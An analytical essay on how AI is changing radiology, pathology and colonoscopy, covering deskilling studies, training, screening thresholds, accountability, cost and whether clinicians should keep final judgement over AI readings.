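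Topol's second proposal, written with Pranav Rajpurkar in 2025, was to give doctors and AI separate tasks. Experiments had shown that the two often work badly together. AI could prepare a case, for instance by summarising the patient's records, before a radiologist interprets the images. Or the radiologist could read the images first and AI could then draft the report. A hospital could also divide the cases, with AI handling some alone, radiologists handling others alone, and the two sharing the rest. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* gives the example of a trauma centre where AI goes first with chest X-rays overnight, but the doctor goes first when teaching residents (doctors in specialist training).

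Giving radiologists and AI separate tasks should reduce the double counting that Agarwal and colleagues found, because radiologists who never see an AI reading of an image can't count it twice. But radiologists still have to know when to distrust the AI's part of the work. If an AI summary of the records leaves out an earlier cancer, the radiologist may not realise there was anything to look up. Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes to test their models, which are still proposals.

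Beger, Korchi and Agten each wrote a job description for 2035 without coordinating, and they disagree about how many radiologists there will be. Korchi, a radiologist, expects demand for imaging to add work faster than AI saves it. Beger, who works for the imaging equipment maker GE HealthCare, expects fewer radiologists with harder jobs. Agten, also a radiologist, expects the profession to split into three groups with very different pay. The table lists the skills each job description would require.

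| Proposal | Work that AI takes over | Skills the doctor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Information specialists (2016) | Simple image reading | Combining imaging, tissue and genetic data, and explaining the result |
| Divided tasks (2025) | One stage of a case, or whole cases | Choosing which cases AI handles, setting thresholds, reading the rest independently |
| Korchi's growing profession | Speed and initial detection | Handling complex cases, leading clinical teams, advising patients, helping to develop AI |
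| Beger's smaller profession | Drafting routine reports | Handling rare and ambiguous cases, auditing errors, noticing when AI gets worse |
| Agten's three groups | Routine reporting | For a few, the hardest cases and control of the AI; for others, ultrasound and needle procedures; for many, fast checking of AI reports |

Readers objected to Agten's third group, who would check AI reports remotely for little more than a trainee's pay, arguing that European law requires a radiologist's signature on each report and would have to change first. This seems backwards, because a law requiring a person to check each result would create the job Agten describes. Somebody would have to sign the reports that AI had written. The American rule that a physician must interpret every mammogram could have the same effect. The AI Act, as described earlier, doesn't generally require a person to check each result.

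There is some evidence that procedures are becoming a separate career. Half of American radiologists did no interventional work (treatments and biopsies guided by imaging) in 2023, up from a third in 2008, according to Imaging Technology News' *Interventional Radiology Continues to be Increasingly Concentrated Among Fewer Radiologists* (2026). The trend long predates today's AI, so it isn't evidence that AI is dividing the profession. But it means that many radiologists who lost routine reading work could not simply switch to procedures.

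### Thresholds, audits and advice

Some of the new skills are statistical, and a doctor can be excellent at reading images without them. Whoever sets a threshold for clearing mammograms has to decide how many extra readings are worth doing to find one more cancer. They also have to notice when the threshold stops working, as happened in London when the AI began flagging more than twice as many women as the first human readers.

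Radiologists responsible for auditing AI need to know that audits are easy to misinterpret. Suppose AI normally misses 2 cancers per 10,000 mammograms it clears, and a fault doubles this to 4. A radiologist rereads 1,000 cleared mammograms and would recognise any cancer among them. She has an 82% chance of finding none if the software is working properly and 67% if it is faulty. Finding no cancer is therefore almost no evidence that the AI is safe.

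Pathologists face a similar change. If a man's AI risk score conflicts with his Gleason grade, someone has to explain to him what each result means, which a pathologist who only assigns grades rarely has to do.

### Colonoscopy without the AI

Doctors who rely on AI may also lose skills they already have. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI marks possible growths on the live video.

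Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

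The comparison was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes evidence from before-and-after comparisons like this one as hypothesis-generating, and Budzyń and colleagues describe their own work the same way.

The study prompted several letters. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that the doctors were reallocating their skills. With AI flagging growths, a doctor might concentrate on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about each growth. This is plausible, but the fall in detection doesn't show that anything else improved. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worry more about visual search. They cite an eye-tracking study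 in which doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when AI was on, which suggests they were waiting for the AI to mark something.

In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues warn that if using AI with some patients makes doctors worse at working without it, the comparison group in a trial will do worse than it would have before AI arrived, and the software will look more useful than it is. The same concern applies to PRAIM, the German breast screening study in which radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI viewer. PRAIM did not test for this effect.

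### Does the loss last?

A Norwegian trial suggests that any loss may be temporary. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The trial counted the patients in whom the doctor found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 mm.

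| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. After it was removed, neither they nor the experienced doctors performed clearly better or worse than before they had it. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after AI was removed were 0.93 times their odds before it was introduced, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The fall in the Polish study corresponds to a ratio of about 0.73, just below that interval, so a lasting loss of that size looks unlikely, although the two studies counted different growths.

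The studies also asked different questions, because the Polish doctors were still using AI with other patients and the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect fades once doctors stop using AI. Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegians gained nothing from AI and may not have relied on it enough to lose anything. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so this isn't a dispute between rival groups.

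The result for the inexperienced doctors is harder to interpret. Their last phase came an average of 17 months after their first, and they would normally have improved in that time. If AI had slowed their learning, that could have cancelled out the improvement and left no visible change. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

Other results are mixed. In a Japanese study, doctors who were good at finding adenomas stayed good at it without AI, but *Reply to Henry and East* advises interpreting the evidence cautiously. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better results from doctors who had trained with AI. The study compared only six doctors, so differences in individual talent could easily explain the result.

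Direct evidence that AI erodes doctors' unaided skill is missing for radiology and pathology. *Augmentation or erosion?* identified only the Polish colonoscopy study as direct evidence of such a loss, though its single author selected the studies and didn't aim to find them all. Experiments on automation bias show that wrong advice can mislead a doctor during one reading, but not that doctors become worse readers over months or years. The colonoscopy figures can't be assumed to apply to radiology, because a radiologist can return to a still image, while an endoscopist has to spot a growth as the camera passes.

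A hospital could test fairly directly whether using AI changes how well its radiologists read mammograms without it. They would read a set of mammograms with known outcomes before the hospital introduced AI, and a similar set, also without AI, every six months afterwards. Radiologists at a hospital without AI would do the same for comparison.

The answer matters most for autonomous triage, because if monitoring detects a fault, the fallback is for radiologists to go back to reading every mammogram. By then they may not have read an ordinary normal mammogram for a year, and there may no longer be enough of them. A programme that relies on this fallback would need to retain enough radiologists and keep them practised at reading ordinary mammograms.

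### Learning what normal looks like

Trainees may never acquire the skill in the first place. Beger and colleagues distinguish "deskilling", the loss of an ability, from "never-skilling", in which trainees skip the basics, and "mis-skilling", in which they adopt the AI's mistakes. Radiologists learn what is normal by seeing scans of many healthy people, whose breasts, lungs and livers vary widely. If AI clears the most obviously normal scans, the normal scans left for trainees will mostly be those that look a little unusual.

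A rough calculation shows what a trainee would gain and lose. Suppose 60 of 10,000 women have a cancer that screening could find, and AI clears 64% of the mammograms, as in Córdoba. Around 3,600 mammograms would remain, including about 57 of the 60 cancers. New American readers must interpret 240 examinations under supervision. Those 240 would include almost 4 cancers on average instead of 1 or 2, which is probably good for learning what cancer looks like. But trainees would see none of the easiest 64%, and if they were used to seeing cancer in one mammogram in 63, they might recall too many women in a programme where the rate is one in 167.

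Experienced readers would also face a harder mix of cases. At the reading speeds in PRAIM, removing the mammograms tagged normal from their workload would raise the average time per mammogram from about 51 to 67 seconds, even if nobody worked more slowly. A manager who counted only mammograms per hour would wrongly conclude that productivity had fallen by almost a quarter.

There would also be fewer mammograms to keep readers in practice. Suppose a service has 50,000 readings a year, enough for ten people to do 5,000 each, the minimum that England expects of a single breast screening arbitrator. If AI removed 64% of the readings, there would be enough for only three or four people. The service would then have to employ fewer readers, accept less practice for each, or have them read some mammograms that AI had already cleared. Beger's smaller profession could come about in this way without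 anyone planning it.

A department could still use cleared scans as teaching cases, adding follow-up results and mixing the scans with cancers in realistic proportions. Trainees could also record their own reading before seeing the AI result. Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend regular sessions with the AI switched off, as well as tests of unaided skill. These precautions are sensible, but it is still unknown whether they work.

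### What training bodies have changed

The clearest change is in endoscopy, where the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published a curriculum for using AI safely. The curriculum covers problems such as doctors' reluctance to use AI. Levartovsky and Kopylov warned in a letter, while professional societies were still developing such guidance, that the evidence for it was scarce.

The Royal College of Radiologists wants the NHS to fund national training in AI, alongside the college's own materials. American mammography rules require extra training before a physician reads a new type of image, but none for working with AI.

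Courses may not be enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which wrong advice from AI still misled physicians who had received training in AI. A hospital therefore shouldn't treat a completed course as evidence that its doctors can catch AI errors. The training may still have helped, since untrained physicians might have done worse.

Sessions without AI also take time. In the UK, 83% of radiology department heads are concerned that staff shortages are harming training. Shortages are also a main reason to adopt AI, so the departments most eager to use it may have the least time to teach trainees to work without it.

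## Should the final judgement stay with clinicians?

Most doctors' organisations want a doctor to decide every case. Some hospital executives want AI to read cases first and doctors to see only those it finds abnormal. A third view is that AI should have authority only over tasks it has performed well.

### A doctor for every case

In June 2020, after a workshop on AI in imaging, the American College of Radiology and Radiological Society of North America (2020) wrote to the FDA. They asked it to wait before creating a route to market for AI that would report normal scans or rule out serious disease by itself. According to Ridley's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*, they argued that scanners and imaging protocols vary widely and that there was no good way to ensure that software kept performing well. They also wanted AI to be as safe as the physicians it replaced, which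 included using context and noticing other diseases, and thought this was "a long way off".

These objections are mostly about missing evidence, so better evidence could answer them. The two societies even welcomed one kind of autonomous AI, which would look for emphysema, fatty liver or osteoporosis in scans taken for another reason and send the result to the patient's care team. That would add a result without replacing any clinician's reading.

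The American College of Radiology still wants a doctor in charge. Its *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which its council approved in 2026 (American College of Radiology, 2026), recommends that only people qualified to interpret the images without AI should use it, and that they should work its output into their own report before anyone stores it or passes it on. Amy Patel, who chairs the college's advocacy network, is more open to autonomous breast screening. She doesn't think it is "inherently a bad idea", but questions whether the evidence and regulation are strong enough to remove a human reader (Hall, 2026, *The Reading Room Podcast*).

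Professional bodies for pathologists make a similar case, sometimes on principle. The College of American Pathologists' *Statement for the Record* (2026) told a congressional subcommittee, "AI tools make predictions. Pathologists make diagnoses." If that is a definition, no trial could justify letting AI issue a diagnosis, however accurate the AI was. Britain's Royal College of Pathologists (2026) is less categorical. It states that AI doesn't replace clinical expertise, and asks for better evidence and a clear division of liability.

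The Doctors Council (2026), a union that represents doctors in New York's public hospitals, asked their managers to "value healers over algorithms". It accepts technology that strengthens physicians' judgement but not technology that replaces it. Its statement of 6 April gives no evidence about accuracy, so it doesn't show that this approach would make patients safer.

This position rests on the claims that a human check improves the result and that the checker must be a doctor. The experiments described earlier give mixed support for the first claim. The second is weaker, because trained radiographers in England already read and arbitrate mammograms. A better version would require the checker to be qualified, whatever their profession.

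Radiologists also have a financial interest in the answer. Wendie Berg, a breast radiologist in Pittsburgh, told the same podcast that many of her colleagues are now paid by how much they read, and that screening brings in much of that income. If AI took over those readings, their pay could change dramatically. This is a reason to judge their safety concerns on the evidence, though it doesn't make those concerns wrong.

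### Katz's proposal and the replies

Mitchell Katz has the opposite interest, since he has to pay the radiologists. At the New York panel in March 2026, he said "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if hospitals took on the regulatory challenge. He expected major savings and better access to breast screening, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace*. He asked the other executives whether they should push New York State to let AI read images without a radiologist. Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital with little money to spare, said this would be "a game-changer".

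The press didn't always report the discussion accurately. Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) credits Katz with the claim that AI is "better than human beings" at finding breast cancer, but Radiology Business attributes it to David Lubarsky, who was describing the software at his own hospitals.

If by "abnormal" Katz means the scans that AI would recall, radiologists would read far fewer scans than in the Córdoba trial, where they still read more than a third. In the Norwegian data, clearing scans with scores of 1 to 9, which is closer to what he described, would miss about 7% of the cancers that radiologists had found, compared with about 3% for scores of 1 to 7. The trial therefore supports a more cautious plan than the one Katz described, and only for mammograms.

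Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that reading by AI alone "would immediately result in patient harm and death". It will harm some patients, because AI will mark some scans that show cancer as normal. But radiologists reading without AI also harm patients by missing cancers, and in the Córdoba trial they missed more than the AI strategy did. Suhail's warning is more convincing for CT and MRI, where no comparable trial has tested leaving scans unread by a radiologist.

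In *Radiologists Respond to CEO Claim of AI Replacing Radiologists*, Hall (2026) reports that Marc Succi of Harvard Medical School compares radiology to flying. Aeroplanes can fly almost autonomously but still carry two pilots, and Succi says he would choose the plane with pilots even if he knew the safety data. However, a pilot can take over during the flight, while a radiologist who discovers a problem months later cannot go back and read the mammogram in time. Succi's remark is better understood as a preference than as a claim about safety. Patients may well share it, and a health service can reasonably take it into account.

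### Authority for some tasks

*Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026), from Britain's Royal College of Radiologists, gives the clearest statement of the third position. It argues that regulators should demand more evidence the more autonomous the AI is and the more its output could affect a patient. By that test, the college thinks the evidence increasingly supports assistive AI in radiology but doesn't yet support autonomous AI. It leaves open the possibility that this will change.

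Some health services, such as American clinics that use IDx-DR, already work this way. Lunit, which sells mammography AI, announced in September 2026 that its software would act as an autonomous second reader in Stockholm, according to Hall's podcast article.

This position requires someone to prove that the AI works for the exact task, keep checking that it does, and withdraw its authority if it stops working. The evidence is fairly good for diabetic eye disease. It is promising but incomplete for normal screening mammograms, because nobody has measured how many more interval cancers there would be if no radiologist read those scans. There is hardly any evidence for most other images.

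People also disagree about who should judge the proof. A contributor to a discussion in The Pathologist argues that the profession must decide which tasks to delegate. Pathologists know the work best, but their jobs depend on the decision. The Royal College of Radiologists would give more of the judging to the national regulator and a shared monitoring system, partly so that companies don't assess their own products. An independent body seems better, provided it includes people who read scans or slides for a living.

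### What the patient's history adds

Rishi Seth, a radiologist who works for the software company Rad AI, argues that detecting an abnormality is only part of the job. His *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* describes radiologists weighing a finding against the patient's symptoms, earlier scans and medical history. This justifies a human reading only if the radiologist has information that the AI lacks and that information changes the result.

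Clinical history plausibly helps in interpreting a CT scan of someone who is seriously ill. For example, a spot on the liver is more worrying in someone who has had bowel cancer than in a healthy person. But in the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, clinical history helped radiologists only slightly.

The argument is weaker for screening, because most of the women have no symptoms and the reader sees little besides their images. A programme could send any woman who mentions a lump to a human reader and still let AI clear others. AI can also use a patient's history. In a letter to the US health department, the American College of Radiology (2026) describes a hypothetical system that would review a patient's earlier scans, notes and laboratory results before suggesting what a liver lesion might be. The stronger objection to narrow AI may be that it ignores diseases outside its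 task, as IDx-DR ignores glaucoma.

### Someone to hold responsible

Seth also argues that when a hospital removes the radiologist, nobody is clearly accountable. The American College of Radiology assigns responsibility to practices and their physicians. AuntMinnieEurope's *ECR* (2026) reports that a session on chest X-rays at this year's European radiology congress reached much the same view, that the human is ultimately responsible for what AI misses.

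In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish explains why this can be unfair. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, a human supervisor can similarly protect the system and its maker by taking the blame, even if the supervisor had little control over what happened.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots made fatal mistakes. Much of the public discussion focused on those mistakes. She points out that automation had also left pilots with little practice at flying by hand, then returned control to them in an emergency.

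A radiologist could end up in a similar position. Suppose her hospital asks her to approve 500 mammograms a day that AI has called normal. At the rate in PRAIM, she would come across a cancer visible to a radiologist about once every 12 working days. If she spent 39 seconds on each mammogram, as the German radiologists did, the work would take nearly five and a half hours a day. If she missed a cancer, her name would be on the report, although the hospital had chosen the software, the threshold and the number of scans. Pathologists who use AIM-NASH have even less control over the scores they sign.

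Still, an accountable person can protect patients in ways that a company's liability insurance can't. A doctor who could lose her licence has a strong reason to refuse to use software she thinks is unsafe. She can also explain an error to the patient and make sure someone acts on it. Without anyone in that role, the patient might have to argue with a hospital and a manufacturer that blame each other.

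Elish's argument doesn't refute this, because she objects to responsibility without control, not to human supervisors. A hospital can fairly hold someone responsible only if it gives that person enough time, information and authority to change the outcome. Requiring a signature on each report doesn't ensure any of these. For autonomous triage, naming a radiologist who can suspend the AI would come closer to meeting these conditions, especially if she also approved the threshold. She would answer for how the system is run, and the manufacturer would answer for the software. The Royal College of Radiologists mentions sole liability for the manufacturer as one option when AI works autonomously, but wants a national debate first.

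### Access and cost

AI that works alone could help people who would otherwise get no reading, and there is good evidence of this for eye disease. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomly assigned 164 young Americans with diabetes to an AI eye examination at their diabetes clinic or a referral to an eye specialist. All of those offered AI had the examination, compared with 22% of those given a referral. Of the patients with an abnormal AI result, 64% then saw a specialist. One of the researchers, Abràmoff, founded the company that makes IDx-DR, but a difference that large is hard to explain by bias.

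The result may not carry over to breast screening, because faster reading helps only if reading is what limits the service. If women are waiting because a hospital has too few machines or people to operate them, AI that clears mammograms won't get them an earlier appointment.

The access argument should be strongest in countries with few radiologists, yet radiologists there may also reject it. Ghana's association of radiologists has told diagnostic centres to stop issuing AI reports without a licensed doctor's authorisation, according to NewsGhana's *Ghana Radiologists Reject Unsupervised AI Imaging Reports*. Its concern about safety is reasonable, since software tested in Europe may perform worse on other machines and diseases. But for a patient in a remote district, AI should perhaps be compared with waiting weeks for a report or never getting one. Autonomous AI would be justified there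 only if it had been tested on local patients and those with abnormal results could get treatment.

Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's public health service, responded to Katz's argument about cost by saying that radiology staff account for less than 1% of the service's $9.2 billion budget, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*. Even if the service could replace every radiologist, it would therefore save less than $92 million a year, which is less than 8% of the $1.2 billion deficit it expects within four years.

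Saving $92 million would be worthwhile even though, as Brunner rightly says, AI won't rescue the county's finances. It is harder to know how much would remain after paying for the software, monitoring and insurance. The American College of Radiology complains in its letter that AI prices are often prohibitive and that radiologists often spend extra time checking the results. If so, assistive AI may cost more than it saves, and Katz is right that the large savings would come only from leaving scans unread. Nobody has yet shown how large those savings would be in an American hospital.

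### A threshold is a value judgement

People who agree on the AI's accuracy could still disagree about when it should classify a scan as abnormal, because finding more disease also means giving more healthy people follow-up tests.

The trade-off can be written as a formula. Suppose $p$ is a woman's chance of having cancer and a missed cancer is $r$ times as bad as an unnecessary test. Testing her does more good than harm on average if:

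$$p > \frac{1}{1+r}$$

The right threshold therefore depends on $r$:

| A missed cancer is as bad as | Test anyone whose chance of cancer is above |
|---|---|
| 2 unnecessary tests | 33% |
| 9 unnecessary tests | 10% |
| 49 unnecessary tests | 2% |
| 99 unnecessary tests | 1% |

A doctor who follows the 2% rule for biopsies in BI-RADS acts as if a six-month delay in finding a cancer were about as bad as 49 unnecessary biopsies. Researchers can measure how the delay affects survival and how often biopsies cause complications, but they can't determine from those measurements how much fear or pain is worth accepting to prevent one death.

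People outside medicine may weigh these harms differently from doctors. *US women's attitudes to false positive mammography results and detection of ductal carcinoma in situ* (2000), a survey of 479 American women by Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues, found that 63% would accept 500 or more false alarms for each life saved. A programme that chose a high threshold to spare women anxiety might be protecting them from something many would accept.

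Overtreatment makes the judgement harder, because finding a cancer isn't always a benefit. If a programme counts detecting any ductal carcinoma in situ as a success, it will choose a lower threshold than if it counts only invasive cancers. In prostate grading, software that labels borderline glands as pattern 4 will miss fewer aggressive cancers but will also move some men from surveillance towards surgery, which can leave them incontinent or impotent.

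Manufacturers have often decided how cautious an AI product should be before a doctor sees it. The College of American Pathologists says that companies design pathology AI to flag anything that might matter. It warns that this can lead to overdiagnosis and inappropriate treatment if pathologists simply accept the results.

### Who should set the threshold?

The manufacturer knows the software best, and Vara's ATMON already sets the threshold for each site. But a manufacturer may choose a threshold for reasons that have little to do with what patients want. If it sells AI by promising to save work, it has a reason to clear more scans, and if it fears lawsuits, it has a reason to flag more.

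Hospitals know their own patients and machines. The American College of Radiology recommends that practices agree on acceptable performance before they test a product, which at least prevents them from lowering their standards after seeing the results. But a hospital in financial trouble could persuade itself that a few more missed cancers were acceptable. If every hospital set its own standard, a woman's chance of being recalled would also depend on where she lived.

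Individual doctors can adapt a decision to the patient, but their thresholds vary, often without their knowing it. For example, pathologists differ widely in how often they assign the lowest Gleason grade.

In countries with an organised screening programme, the programme is the best body to make the value judgement. It invites the women, pays for the follow-up tests and can eventually count the interval cancers. It can also publish its reasons and include patients in the decision. It should decide how many missed cancers and unnecessary recalls are acceptable, and leave the hospital and manufacturer to find the software score that meets those limits at each site. Those scores may differ between sites and may have to change over time, as the threshold in London did.

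The United States has no national breast screening programme, so a professional body would probably have to set the limits, as the American College of Radiology does with BI-RADS. Because radiologists have a financial interest, patients and independent statisticians should have real influence over the limits.

Patients should have the most influence after grading, when they choose a treatment. Two men with the same Gleason grade and AI risk score may reasonably choose differently if one dreads cancer and the other dreads incontinence. A single label such as "high risk" can hide that choice, so doctors should explain the estimated risk and what each option would change.

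### What patients accept

British polling suggests that most people accept AI in radiology, but not necessarily AI that works alone. The Royal College of Radiologists reports that 80% supported its use in some capacity, provided there was sufficient clinical oversight. That 80% would include someone who supports only software that sorts a radiologist's worklist. The College's *AI in the NHS* reports that only 46% had heard of AI being used in the NHS, so many may not have thought about the question.

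In *Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ongena, Yakar and colleagues (2021) asked 922 women in a Dutch survey about more specific arrangements, and 78% thought a human check was necessary. Letting AI select which mammograms get a second reading was favoured by 32% and opposed by 42%. About 38% supported AI as the second reader, and almost as many had no view either way. These answers are consistent with Seth's claim that patients "largely prefer" AI as a second reader to AI as a replacement, but support for AI as the second reader was only lukewarm.

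These women answered before the large screening trials had reported. Some might change their minds if they learned that an AI strategy had found more cancers than two radiologists. Others might still want a person to look, as Succi would want pilots on his plane. A survey that described the trial results, including the cancers AI missed, would be more useful than another survey about trust in general.

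People's behaviour can also differ from their survey answers. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, offered American students a free stress assessment. About 40% signed up when told that a doctor would do it, but only 26% when told that a computer would. Students considering a stress test differ from women invited for breast screening, but the result suggests that openness about AI could lead some women to stay away. If many did, the programme could miss more cancers than it gained the ability to detect through better reading.

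### Telling patients and offering a human reading

Hiding the AI would be a poor answer to that risk, because women who discovered later that no person had looked at their mammograms might stop trusting the programme altogether. Britain's National Commission on regulating healthcare AI found broad public support for AI in healthcare only if there were strong safety standards, human oversight and openness about when AI is used, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* (2026). The American College of Radiology encourages openness with patients even where the law doesn't require it, and suggests national standards for disclosure where the risk justifies them.

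The case for telling patients is strongest when AI has the final say. Someone who receives an all-clear probably assumes that a person gave it, whereas patients may not care whether software sorted the worklist. A useful letter would state that software had checked the mammogram and that no radiologist had looked at it. It could add that, in studies so far, radiologists found cancer in roughly 2 to 6 of every 10,000 mammograms the software would have cleared, and that a woman who notices a lump should see a doctor even after an all-clear.

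A programme could also offer a human reading to anyone who wants one. If one in ten of the women whom AI would have cleared in Córdoba asked for a reading by a single radiologist, that would add about 2,000 readings, or 5% of the readings saved by using AI. Even if half of them asked, the programme would keep three quarters of the saving.

The human reading should be in addition to the AI reading, because a woman who chose a radiologist instead of AI might lower her chance of having a cancer found. Women should be able to request it by ticking a box on the invitation. If they had to phone or write to the clinic, those with more time, confidence and fluency in the language would get the extra reading most often.
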